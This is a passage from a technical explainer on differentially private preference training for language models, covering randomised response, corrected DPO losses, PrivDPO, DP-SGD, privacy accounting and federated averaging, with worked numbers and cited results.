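Let $f$ be the chance that the phone flips the rating. A report of "thumbs-down" has probability $1-f$ if the nurse clicked thumbs-down and $f$ if the nurse clicked thumbs-up. Differential privacy lets these two probabilities differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The phone should flip as rarely as this allows, so $(1-f)/f = e^{\varepsilon}$, which gives

$$1-f = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

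At ε = 1, the phone flips each rating with probability 26.9% and otherwise reports it unchanged. The probability of a flip rises to 37.8% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 0, where the report carries no information about the rating.

Questions with more than two answers need more noise. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a version for $K$ possible answers that keeps the true answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+K-1)$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If an agent's permission prompt offers "yes", "no" and "yes, and don't ask again", the true answer is kept 57.6% of the time at ε = 1.

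Reusing a randomised report causes no further privacy loss, as *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) explains. If the phone randomises the nurse's click once at ε = 1, five rounds of training on that report still guarantee ε = 1, compared with ε = 5 for five rounds on the raw click.

### What flipping does to a preference

Suppose a share $P$ of users prefer an answer to a refusal. After flipping, the share who appear to prefer it is

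$$(1-f)P + f(1-P) = f + (1-2f)P$$

Randomising labels at ε = 1 shrinks a 90% majority to 68%. The majority label stays the same, but a model that treats the reported labels as true will learn a much weaker preference than users actually have.

The distortion is worst for strong preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that users prefer one to the other. Even if users are unanimous, the reported odds are only $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, so the fitted gap cannot exceed ε. At ε = 1, a mild preference with a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.23, and an overwhelming one with a gap of 5 shrinks to 0.98. If the first is about tone and the second is about refusing to help build a bomb, the second should count ten times as much, but the model will learn to count it only about four times as much.

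With KTO, flipped labels can reverse what the model learns. Suppose good examples are scarce and the developer gives each one ten times the weight of a bad one. At ε = 1, a response that a user disliked has a 73.1% chance of keeping its bad label, in which case training pushes its probability down with weight 1. There is a 26.9% chance that the label flips to good, in which case training pushes its probability up with weight 10. The upward push is larger on average (2.69 against 0.73), so training makes the disliked response more likely. This can happen whenever one weight is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other.

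### Correcting the loss

Because the developer knows how often the phones flip, the training loss can allow for it. Let $\ell(y)$ be the ordinary loss for a label $y$, and $\ell(\bar y)$ the loss for the opposite label. The developer needs a corrected loss $\hat\ell$ that averages out to the ordinary one over the coin toss, whichever label is true:

$$(1-f)\,\hat\ell(y) + f\,\hat\ell(\bar y) = \ell(y), \qquad f\,\hat\ell(y) + (1-f)\,\hat\ell(\bar y) = \ell(\bar y)$$

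Multiplying the first equation by $1-f$ and the second by $f$, and then subtracting, removes $\hat\ell(\bar y)$ and leaves

$$\hat\ell(y) = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell(y) - f\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2f}$$

At ε = 1, this is 1.58 times the loss for the reported label minus 0.58 times the loss for the opposite one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives this loss for DPO with randomly flipped labels. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same loss, up to a constant factor, to train reward models on randomised labels. The same algebra works for KTO if the developer fixes the weights in advance and estimates the model's drift without using the labels.

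The correction makes the training signal noisier. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, flipping shrinks the average rating by a factor of $1-2f$. Dividing by $1-2f$ restores the average but also enlarges the random error. When opinion is evenly split, the variance grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2f)^2} = \left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2$$

With randomised labels, a developer needs about 4.7 times as many ratings for the same precision at ε = 1, and about 16.7 times as many at ε = 0.5. So 100,000 ratings randomised at ε = 1 give about the same precision as 21,000 unrandomised ones.

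Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan tested the correction by training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 preference pairs and flipped 40% of the labels, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.4. The reviews averaged 0.99 on a sentiment classifier with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO on the flipped labels. Label smoothing, a common remedy for unreliable labels, averaged 0.83. It makes the model less confident in every label, although flipping has already made preferences look too weak. The task was easy because the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. Choices between an answer and a refusal are often much closer.

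### Noise along a single line

Jiang and colleagues arrived at a private form of DPO by a different route. Their method, PrivDPO, starts from the gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights. For a pair in which a user preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the DPO gradient is

$$-\beta\,\psi\,v, \qquad v = \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \psi = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(y_l)-r_\theta(y_w)\,]\big)$$

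The vector $v$ is the direction that makes $y_w$ more probable relative to $y_l$. The number $\psi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the wrong preference. It starts at 0.5 and falls as the model learns the pair.

If the user had preferred $y_l$, the direction would be $-v$ and the multiplier $1-\psi$, so the gradient would be $-\beta(\psi-1)v$. The user's choice only changes the multiplier of $v$ from $\psi$ to $\psi-1$. Both gradients lie on the same line, which depends on the model, the prompt and the two responses, but not on the user's choice. PrivDPO therefore adds noise only to the multiplier. DP-SGD adds noise in every one of the model's billions of dimensions, and in the team's trial the model trained with it learned very little even at ε = 16.

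PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with one of two values:

$$\begin{cases}\psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[10pt] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\end{cases}$$

At the start of training with ε = 1, these are 1.08 and −1.08. The model takes a step about twice as large as usual, in the right direction 73.1% of the time and the wrong direction 26.9% of the time. The average is 0.5, as in ordinary DPO. If the user had made the opposite choice, the same two steps would be possible with their probabilities swapped. An observer who sees the step can therefore change their odds about the user's choice by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

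### The same noise on the user's phone

PrivDPO turns out to be equivalent to randomised response with the corrected loss. If the phone reports the true preference, the corrected loss multiplies $-\beta v$ by

$$\frac{(1-f)\,\psi - f(\psi-1)}{1-2f} = \psi + \frac{f}{1-2f} = \psi + \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

If the phone flips the preference, the multiplier is

$$\frac{(1-f)(\psi-1) - f\psi}{1-2f} = \psi - \frac{1-f}{1-2f} = \psi - 1 - \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

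These two values and their probabilities are the same as PrivDPO's. The corrected loss removes the bias of randomised response using only the flipped labels, although Jiang and colleagues write that nobody can remove it simply by processing those labels.

In PrivDPO as published, the developer holds the true preferences and adds noise during training. The algebra shows that each user's phone could randomly flip the preference instead, so users would not have to trust the developer with the true one. For a single pass through the data, the model would learn just as well at the same ε. Central privacy usually gives better accuracy than local privacy, but PrivDPO loses that advantage because it randomises each preference separately.

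Flipping labels on the phone is also better for repeated training, because the developer can reuse a flipped label with no further loss of privacy. PrivDPO draws fresh noise each time it uses a pair, so two passes must use ε = 0.5 each to stay within a total of ε = 1. Averaged over the two passes, the noise in the multiplier would have about twice the variance of the noise from a single flip at ε = 1.

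Reuse has a different risk, however, because a model trained many times on the same reports could memorise the flips. In ordinary DPO, a pair affects training less as the model learns it, but with the correction at ε = 1, the multiplier for the reported preference never falls below 0.58, even if the phone flipped it. Jiang and colleagues used each pair only once, so their results don't show how serious this would be.

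### Results on real preferences

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on Anthropic-HH, the dataset also known as HH-RLHF, with a 3-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Accuracy here is the share of new pairs for which training favoured the response that people preferred, and the margin measures how strongly it did so on average:

| Training method | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Margin, ε = 1 |
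|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomised response | 58.6% | 60.3% | 0.109 |
| PrivDPO | 59.4% | 63.6% | 0.316 |
| DPO without privacy | 64.8% | 64.8% | 0.393 |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy compared with DPO without privacy. Plain randomised response did worst on the margin, as expected if flipping labels mainly makes preferences look weaker. Most runs used a single random seed, and accuracy varied by about one point between seeds in preliminary tests, so the difference between the two private methods at ε = 0.5 could be due to chance.

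The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to plain randomised response. At ε = 1, its average step at the start of training is 46% as large as PrivDPO's, because the flipped labels cancel out some of the true ones. All the methods used the same learning rate and made one pass through the data, so a higher rate for randomised response might have closed part of the gap. The team did not include randomised response with the corrected loss, which should match PrivDPO.

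Larger models did better with PrivDPO. At ε = 0.5, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 65.2%, compared with 55.5% for plain randomised response. At the same ε, GPT-4.1 preferred the small Qwen model's PrivDPO responses to its ordinary DPO responses 48.7% of the time. For two other small models, the figures were 40.2% and 42.7%, so how much privacy reduces response quality depends on the model as well as the noise.

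PrivDPO protected preference labels against a simple attack, in which the attacker tried to guess which response a person had preferred. Training with ordinary DPO improved the guesses by 9.8 percentage points more on pairs in the training data than on new pairs. With PrivDPO at ε = 1, the difference was 0.6 percentage points.

These results don't show the effect on refusals. The dataset mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and Jiang and colleagues report one accuracy figure for both. A small overall drop in accuracy could hide a larger drop on the pairs that teach a model when to refuse.

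Qi and colleagues also found that randomising labels was more accurate than DP-SGD at most privacy levels. They trained two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to predict typical answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Above an ε of about 10, randomising labels did about as well as training without privacy. This is unsurprising because at ε = 9 they would expect it to change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels. DP-SGD protects the question as well as the answer, so the two methods don't offer the same protection at the same ε.

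The team rewrote each survey question 20 times and, by its description, randomised the label of each version separately, even though all 20 versions had the same true answer. An ε of 1 for each version therefore guarantees only ε = 20 for the answer itself, and someone who saw all 20 noisy copies could usually work out the original. A developer would make the same mistake with user feedback if a phone sent a newly randomised copy of the same thumbs-down each time it synced.

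### What the conversation still reveals

Randomising a label leaves the prompt and the responses unprotected, and the rest of the conversation may reveal the label as well. If the nurse clicks thumbs-down and then writes "That's no help, I need this for a leaflet", flipping the rating protects very little. The guarantee limits only what the report adds to an observer's knowledge, and someone who has read that message already knows almost everything the rating would reveal. Agent logs have the same weakness, because a command that a user denied doesn't run, so anyone who sees the agent's next steps can usually tell what the user decided. A developer who wants to hide these decisions would have to remove the later steps too, although they often contain the user's reason.

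Each rating also needs more noise when one person sends many. Suppose the nurse rates ten responses and the developer promises ε = 1 for all ten together. If the phone sends them all, it can use only ε = 0.1 for each. It then flips 47.5% of them, which increases the variance about 400-fold, so the ten reports together are worth about 0.025 of a clean rating. If the phone instead picks one rating at random and sends it at ε = 1, that report is worth 0.21 of a clean rating. Sending less feedback from each person can therefore teach the model more, but it also makes it less likely that the one rating about an important refusal will be sent.

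### How far more data can help

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan proved how much label privacy must cost in a simple setting. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, and the developer estimates the weights from $n$ preferences. Up to constants, privacy adds the following to the error:

$$\text{local: } \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{central: } \frac{\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\varepsilon n}$$

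where $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ stands for some power of $d$. With a hundred times more preferences, the local cost falls by a factor of 10 and the central cost by a factor of 100. Central privacy does better here because the method adds noise once to the whole training objective. No local method can improve on the local rate, and randomised response with the corrected loss achieves it.

The proof assumes that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the features and weights are bounded in size, and that only the labels are private. Bounding the simplest measure of error in the weights also requires pairs that vary enough to estimate every weight. The hidden constant in the upper bound grows exponentially with the largest gap between two responses' scores, and includes a factor of about 150 when that gap is 5. The guarantee is therefore weakest for datasets that contain near-unanimous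 preferences, such as a preference for refusing to help build a bomb.

An accurate reward model is only useful if it leads to a good chatbot. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, therefore studied how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, measured by its reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original model. With randomised preferences, they proved that this shortfall is at most of the order of

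$$\frac{1}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n}$$

for ε up to 1, and that no other local method can achieve a better rate with enough data. Doubling the number of preferences should therefore roughly halve the shortfall.

Wu and colleagues also assume the Bradley-Terry model and a bounded true reward that the reward model can represent. Their other main assumption, which matters more for refusals, is that the responses people compare, all generated by the original model, cover what the best model would do. Suppose the best model would always refuse a dangerous request, but the original model refuses it once in 1,000 attempts. Only about one in 500 pairs would include a refusal, so people would rarely have the chance to prefer one. The lower bound grows with this kind of mismatch, so a better algorithm could not avoid the problem using the same data.

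The team tested its method on a model with 1 billion parameters, using 38,821 preference pairs about helpfulness. The variance formula gives a rough idea of how many clean pairs the randomised ones were worth:

| Training | Equivalent clean pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 53.8% |
| Private method, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private method, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
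| Private method, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| Ordinary DPO, no privacy | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the model learned nothing useful, as one would expect from about 100 pairs. At ε = 2, the noise removed less than half of the information, yet the private model was almost ten points behind DPO. Some of that gap probably comes from the method, which uses a separate reward model and deliberately cautious scores. Wu and colleagues did not test their method without privacy, so one can't tell how much.

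### Agent denials after randomisation

Randomised response does more damage to lopsided feedback, such as approvals and denials of agent actions. In the earlier estimate based on figures from Anthropic, users deny 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the paid testers did, and 3% of safe ones, so a denial multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5. At ε = 1, the chance of a reported denial becomes

$$0.269 + 0.462\times 0.136 = 0.332 \quad\text{(dangerous)}, \qquad 0.269 + 0.462\times 0.03 = 0.283 \quad\text{(safe)}$$

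The factor falls to $0.332/0.283$, or about 1.2. Most reported denials are now approvals that the coin flipped. The problem persists even when ε is fairly large:

| ε | Labels flipped | Extra variance for evenly split labels | Factor by which a denial multiplies the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0% | ×1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.7% | ×1.03 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.7% | ×1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 26.9% | ×4.7 | 1.2 |
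| 0.5 | 37.8% | ×16.7 | 1.07 |

At ε = 3, the phone flips 4.7% of labels. Evenly split ratings lose little information, but a denial loses about half its effect on the odds, because false denials of safe commands outnumber the 3% that users really made.

Randomising labels nearly removes one of the best uses of denials, choosing commands for experts to review. In the earlier example with 100,000 commands, about one in 220 real denials was of a dangerous command. After randomisation at ε = 1, there would be about 28,000 reported denials, and only one in 850 would be of a dangerous command, hardly better than the one in 1,000 among all commands.

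Pooling many decisions about the same kind of command works better. Suppose users deny 13.6% of commands that delete a database and 3% of commands that run tests. At ε = 1, the developer can estimate these rates by subtracting 0.269 from each reported rate and dividing by 0.462. For the difference to be three times its standard error, the developer needs about 1,600 decisions about each kind of command, compared with about 120 without privacy. That is feasible for common commands, but it only works if the developer groups the dangerous ones together.

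### Mistakes that the correction leaves in place

With enough data, the correction recovers what users decided, including their mistakes. If they approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, the corrected approval rate will also be 86.4%. The developer can correct for the coin toss because it is independent of the command and flips labels at a known rate. The same correction can't remove users' mistakes, because they depend on the command, on how tired users are and on what they want, and the developer doesn't know how often they occur.

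Two theoretical papers, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) and *SquareχPO* (2025), distinguish labels that are wrong before randomisation from labels that someone corrupts afterwards. A tired programmer's mistaken approval is wrong before the phone randomises it, so correcting for the randomisation restores the mistake. The same correction amplifies false reports that bypass the randomisation.

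A developer cannot correct users' mistakes in the same way, even though Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan designed their loss for unreliable human labels. Their method assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong and that this chance is below one half. Among the testers, the error rate was 86.4% for dangerous commands and probably a few per cent for safe ones, so no single flip rate fits both.

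Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation: trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. If the held-back labels come from the same users, they contain the same mistakes, so a model that approves most dangerous commands will appear to be right. To measure the two error rates separately, the developer would need a sample of commands that experts had already labelled dangerous or safe.

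## Adding noise during training

Flipping the nurse's rating leaves the question about paracetamol unprotected, so a model can still memorise it. A developer can protect the question, the responses and the rating together by adding noise to the training process. The usual method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, which is the standard procedure for training neural networks.

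### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training works through the data in small batches. For each example in a batch, it computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's weights to reduce the loss on that example. It then moves the weights using the average gradient. DP-SGD changes this in four ways:

1. It shortens, or clips, any example's gradient that is longer than a limit $C$, so that no record can change the batch's total by more than $C$.
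2. It adds up the clipped gradients.
3. It adds random noise to every coordinate of the sum and updates the weights with the result.
4. A privacy accountant, a program that tracks privacy loss, combines the cost of all the updates into one ε and δ.

For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, one update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big\} + \xi\right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)$$

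Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in each coordinate. A larger $\sigma$ gives stronger privacy.

The noise hides the whole gradient, so the privacy guarantee covers everything used to compute it, including the nurse's question. The noise doesn't hide the conversation itself from the developer.

Random sampling reduces the privacy loss from each update. If a batch contains a random 1% of the records, an observer doesn't know whether the nurse's record was in it. An update that would have a privacy loss of ε = 1 for a record certain to be in the batch then has a loss of about 0.017.

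A model with a valid privacy guarantee can still leak information about which records it was trained on. Gao and Yang tried to tell training records from other records using models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4. For one 4-billion-parameter model, their attack scored a training record above one from outside the training set 70% of the time, compared with 74% without privacy protection. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because an ε of 4 allows up to about 98%.

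### One failed trial and one success

Jiang and colleagues had no success with DP-SGD when they used DPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic-HH at ε = 16. Accuracy on new pairs was 55%, compared with 64.8% without privacy, and the average margin was 0.01 instead of 0.39. The loss fell from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO reached 0.62. Varying the clipping limit between 0.1 and 100 made no clear difference.

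Training also took six times as long as ordinary DPO. It needed more than 80 GB of memory on each processor, and larger models ran out of memory. Results were similar with two other small models, including Pythia-2.8B.

The number of weights helps explain the failure. With gradients clipped to length 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.37 in each coordinate, which is small compared with the sum of 64 gradients that all point the same way. But across three billion coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 20,000, and most of it moves the weights in directions unrelated to preferences.

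Gao and Yang had much more success with DP-SGD, using the same dataset and Pythia-2.8B. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses and then applied DPO. GPT-4o compared the model's responses with the ones people had preferred in the test data:

| Stage | Win rate, ε = 2 | Win rate, no privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| After imitation | 31.5% | 32.0% |
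| After DPO | 37.0% | 38.7% |

The DPO stage added 5.5 percentage points with privacy and 6.7 without it. Both teams protected the whole record, but one measured win rate and the other measured accuracy on preference pairs. A win rate can improve for reasons that accuracy on preference pairs doesn't capture.

The settings also differed. Gao and Yang tried several learning rates and chose one for DPO 20 times higher than Jiang and colleagues' rate. They also made three passes through their DPO data instead of one, and their privacy accounting took advantage of random sampling. Jiang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method. Their optimiser, AdamW, takes smaller steps in coordinates where recent gradients have been large, so noise would have shrunk the useful part of each step. A higher learning rate might have compensated. The failed trial is therefore weak evidence against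 DP-SGD in general.

Ghost clipping partly solves the memory problem by computing the length of each gradient without storing the gradient itself. Gao and Yang used it to train models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Privacy lowered win rates more on a smaller dataset, OpenAssistant, which had 14,167 training pairs compared with 160,800 in Anthropic-HH. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from 59.1% without privacy to 45.8% at ε = 4. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 4.5 points on the same data, so the size of the drop also depends on the model or its training settings.

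Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, adapted AdamW to private training by subtracting the known variance of the noise from the optimiser's estimate of gradient size, so that noise shrinks the steps less. With DPO, they report improvements of up to 15% over existing methods at ε between 2 and 5, as scored by a reward model. Their ε values are hard to compare with others because the published algorithm clips the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, and because they describe their privacy accounting in conflicting ways.

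None of these tests measured refusals separately.

### Protecting all of one person's feedback

In record-level DP-SGD, ten conversations from the nurse produce ten gradients, which together can change the sum by up to $10C$. User-level training averages each person's gradients and then limits the norm of that average to $C$, so the nurse can change the sum by at most $C$, regardless of how many ratings they give.

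AUP-RLHF, a method by Zhang and colleagues for training a reward model, reduces the noise this requires. When each person contributes many labels, the average gradients of different people tend to be close together, just as averages of many dice rolls vary less than single rolls. The noise then only has to hide differences within that narrow range.

The method first checks, with some noise for privacy, that most users' averages are close together, and stops training if they aren't. It then removes outliers by dropping users whose average is close to fewer than half of the others, keeping those close to at least two thirds, and deciding at random in between. This could remove users who give malicious feedback, but it could also remove a user with rare expertise, such as the only toxicologist in the batch.

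The team tested AUP-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users contributing 50 preference labels each. The method protected the labels and treated the text as public. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those from the same 2-billion-parameter model before preference training. At ε = 3, the trained model won only 39% of comparisons, so training had made the summaries worse, and the other private methods also stayed below 50%. At ε = 8, the trained model won 63%, the first useful result, but this setting lets an observer's odds change by a factor of about 3,000.

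At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF needed a noise level of 0.19, compared with 0.75 for standard user-level DP-SGD. At ε = 1, both needed about 2.4, so the advantage disappeared under strong privacy. Spreading the same total number of labels across more people, with five labels each instead of 50, cut AUP-RLHF's noise at ε = 8 by more than half.

With randomised response, a phone would have to flip about 46% of the labels to guarantee ε = 8 for all 50 together.

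### Keeping the noise in the reward model

A developer can also apply private training only to the reward model, then use its scores to guide a chatbot. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes this and protects the whole record, including the prompt.

Their reward model uses a frozen language model to turn each prompt and response into a list of features. The score is a weighted sum of these features, and training changes only the weights. If $\phi_w$ and $\phi_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, the gradient for one pair is

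$$-\alpha\,(\phi_w - \phi_l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If every feature vector has norm at most $L$, every gradient has norm at most $2L$, so clipping at $2L$ never changes a gradient. DPO gradients have no such bound and can become very large when the model assigns a response very low probability.

Cho and Sun tested three methods with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 32,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. They measured how often each method gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one:

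| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model, then private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The comparison favours the last method because its score came from a model trained to rank responses. The other two scores were the total log-probability of each response, which also depends on length and fluency. A better ranking score doesn't prove that the resulting chatbot gives better answers.

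The private reward model hardly improved as ε rose, which suggests that the frozen features limited it more than the noise did. This fits the team's theory. With $n$ pairs and $d$ features, the chatbot's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{kd}{n} + \frac{kd}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $k$ is the strength of training and the second term is the cost of privacy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 32,000 pairs at ε = 0.5 make that cost about 8,000 times smaller than the ordinary error. The proof assumes that a weighted sum of the features captures the true reward, and that the original model's responses cover those of the policies it considers.

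In small simulations, the approach didn't always do better than private DPO. With 100 pairs and a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, its shortfall was 0.323, compared with 0.176 for private DPO. With 1,000 pairs, its shortfall was smaller, at 0.070 compared with 0.093.

### From private scores to a chatbot

Best-of-N selection can use the private reward model to guide the chatbot without further training. For each request, the original model generates several responses, and the chatbot returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

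In an example from Cho and Sun, a user asks for a company founder's phone number. When the reward model chose from two or four candidate responses, the selected response gave a made-up number. When it chose from eight, 16 or 32, the selected response was a refusal. This is a single example, but it shows how the method depends on the original model, because the reward model can't select a refusal that isn't among the candidates. If the original model refuses such a request 10% of the time, a set of two candidates will include a refusal 19% of the time, and a set of 32 will include one 97% of the time. To reach 97%, the developer has to generate 32 responses to every request.

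The reward model's guarantee extends to the chatbot as long as no later step uses the private data again. To avoid generating 32 responses, a developer might use reinforcement learning to train a new chatbot on the reward model's private scores. If the prompts for this training are public, the chatbot keeps the reward model's ε. If they come from users' conversations, the guarantee covers only the reward model, because the nurse's question enters training again without noise and the chatbot may memorise it.

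The developer could also make this second stage private, using records from people whose data was not used in the first. Each person's data then enters only one stage, so two stages at ε = 1 still guarantee ε = 1 for everyone, but each stage has less data. If both stages use the same records, their ε values add up.

Data can also leak before private training begins. Developers often start by training the model to imitate preferred responses, and this reveals the response each person chose. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training on both responses equally. That hides the choice but not the text, so it isn't enough when the prompt is sensitive.

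### Synthetic preference pairs

Gao and Yang's method for making synthetic preference pairs also relies on private reward models. It divides its privacy budget between three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers. Subtracting the rejected response's list from the preferred one's gives a rough description of what the person liked.
2. Two private procedures reduce each description to 20 numbers and sort the descriptions into five groups. At a total ε of 2, each procedure uses 0.25.
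3. DP-SGD trains one reward model per group with the remaining 1.5. Each record belongs to only one group, so training five models costs no more privacy than training one.

For each public prompt, the method picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked. That group's reward model scores five generated responses, and the method pairs the best with the worst, discarding the pair if the two scores are too close. Developers can use the finished dataset with any number of models and training methods without further privacy loss.

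On Anthropic-HH at ε = 2, the method had a win rate of 56.5%, compared with 37.0% for DP-SGD on real pairs. Without privacy noise, the method's win rate was only one point higher. On OpenAssistant, the attack partly succeeded against DP-SGD but did no better than guessing against models trained on synthetic data.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the language model that wrote the responses. On Anthropic-HH, imitating the preferred synthetic responses reached 55.2%, and DPO added only 1.3 points. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, the researchers also ran DP-SGD on pairs written by the same language model. This raised its win rate from 6.1% to 9.5%, compared with 11.9% for the full synthetic method. Better responses therefore account for about 60% of the gap between the two methods.

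Synthetic responses can lose their advantage over DP-SGD on real pairs when the model that generates them is poorly matched to the model being trained. A Qwen model won 86.5% of comparisons when trained on responses from another Qwen model, but 51.7% when the responses came from a Llama model. DP-SGD on real pairs had a win rate of 54.9%.

This dependence could be a serious problem for refusals. Users' preferences only affect which of the generator's responses the method selects. If the generator refuses every question about paracetamol doses, both responses in each pair will be refusals, and the nurse's complaint can't produce an example of a good answer.

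### The cost of retraining every five hours

Continual training uses up a privacy budget quickly. A developer who copied the five-hour update cycle that Cursor uses for its coding agent would run 1,752 rounds a year. If one person's data entered every round at ε = 0.1, simple addition would give a total of about 175. The guarantee would then allow an observer's odds to change by a factor of about $10^{76}$, so it would offer no meaningful protection.

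Simple addition assumes that every round reveals as much as it possibly could. In practice, the noise sometimes points an observer the wrong way. If the developer accepts a small δ, a standard theorem gives a tighter total for $T$ rounds:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = T\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} + \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $T = 1{,}752$, ε = 0.1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, the total is about 29. The theorem also applies to PrivDPO, but Jiang and colleagues use simple addition there because their guarantee has no δ.

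Exact accounting for Gaussian noise gives a much lower figure. If the noise in each round is just enough for ε = 0.1 with δ = $10^{-6}$, the total ε for the year is about 5.2 with δ = $10^{-5}$. Exact accounting makes the estimate of the worst-case risk more accurate without changing the model or the noise.

Limiting how often each person contributes reduces the risk itself. If the developer uses a person's data in at most ten rounds a year, simple addition gives a total of 1. If it uses the data only once, the total stays at 0.1 no matter how many rounds follow, because later models depend on that data only through an output that is already private. Enforcing this limit requires some form of user ID, and the developer loses most of the feedback from its most frequent users.

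With enough users, a developer could instead add more noise to each round. If each round made one update, keeping the year's total at ε = 1 with δ = $10^{-5}$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 156 times the clipping limit. The gradients of 100,000 people who agree could sum to 100,000 times the limit, so the noise would barely affect the result. In any one round, however, it would obscure a lesson that only 100 of them supported.

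Another option is to train on the private feedback once, with noise, to produce a reward model or a synthetic dataset, and then run as many updates as needed on public prompts without further privacy loss. The feedback would then become outdated. If an update made the chatbot refuse questions it used to answer, the old reward model would not reflect the resulting complaints.

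## Federated training and manipulated feedback

Adding noise during training protects a nurse's conversation from people who study the finished model, but the developer still has a copy. Federated training leaves the data where it is, so a hospital could train a model on its staff's ratings without sending their conversations to anyone. The developer then has to rely on contributions it may be unable to check, some of which may be false.

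### One round of training

The standard method is federated averaging, which Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, describe step by step:

1. The server sends the current model's weights to the participants, called clients. A client may be a phone or a whole organisation.
2. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own data, which gives it new weights $\theta_k$.
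3. The clients send their new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round with the result:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1\theta_1 + n_2\theta_2 + \dots + n_K\theta_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, and $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ has. For preference training, clients can use the DPO or KTO loss in step 2. Sending a whole language model back and forth is slow, so clients often train and send only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

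If the server can't see the data, it can't check the example count $n_k$ that each client reports. Suppose ten clients have 500 examples each. If one claims to have 5,000, its weight in the average rises from 10% to 53%. Weighting all clients equally prevents this, but then a hospital with ten ratings has as much influence as one with 10,000.

### What the server can still learn

Federated training alone does not guarantee privacy, because each update depends on the client's data and nothing limits how much it reveals. If the nurse's phone takes one DPO step on a single preference pair, the nurse's choice only determines which way the weights move along a line. A server that has the text of the pair can compute that line and infer the choice from the direction of the update.

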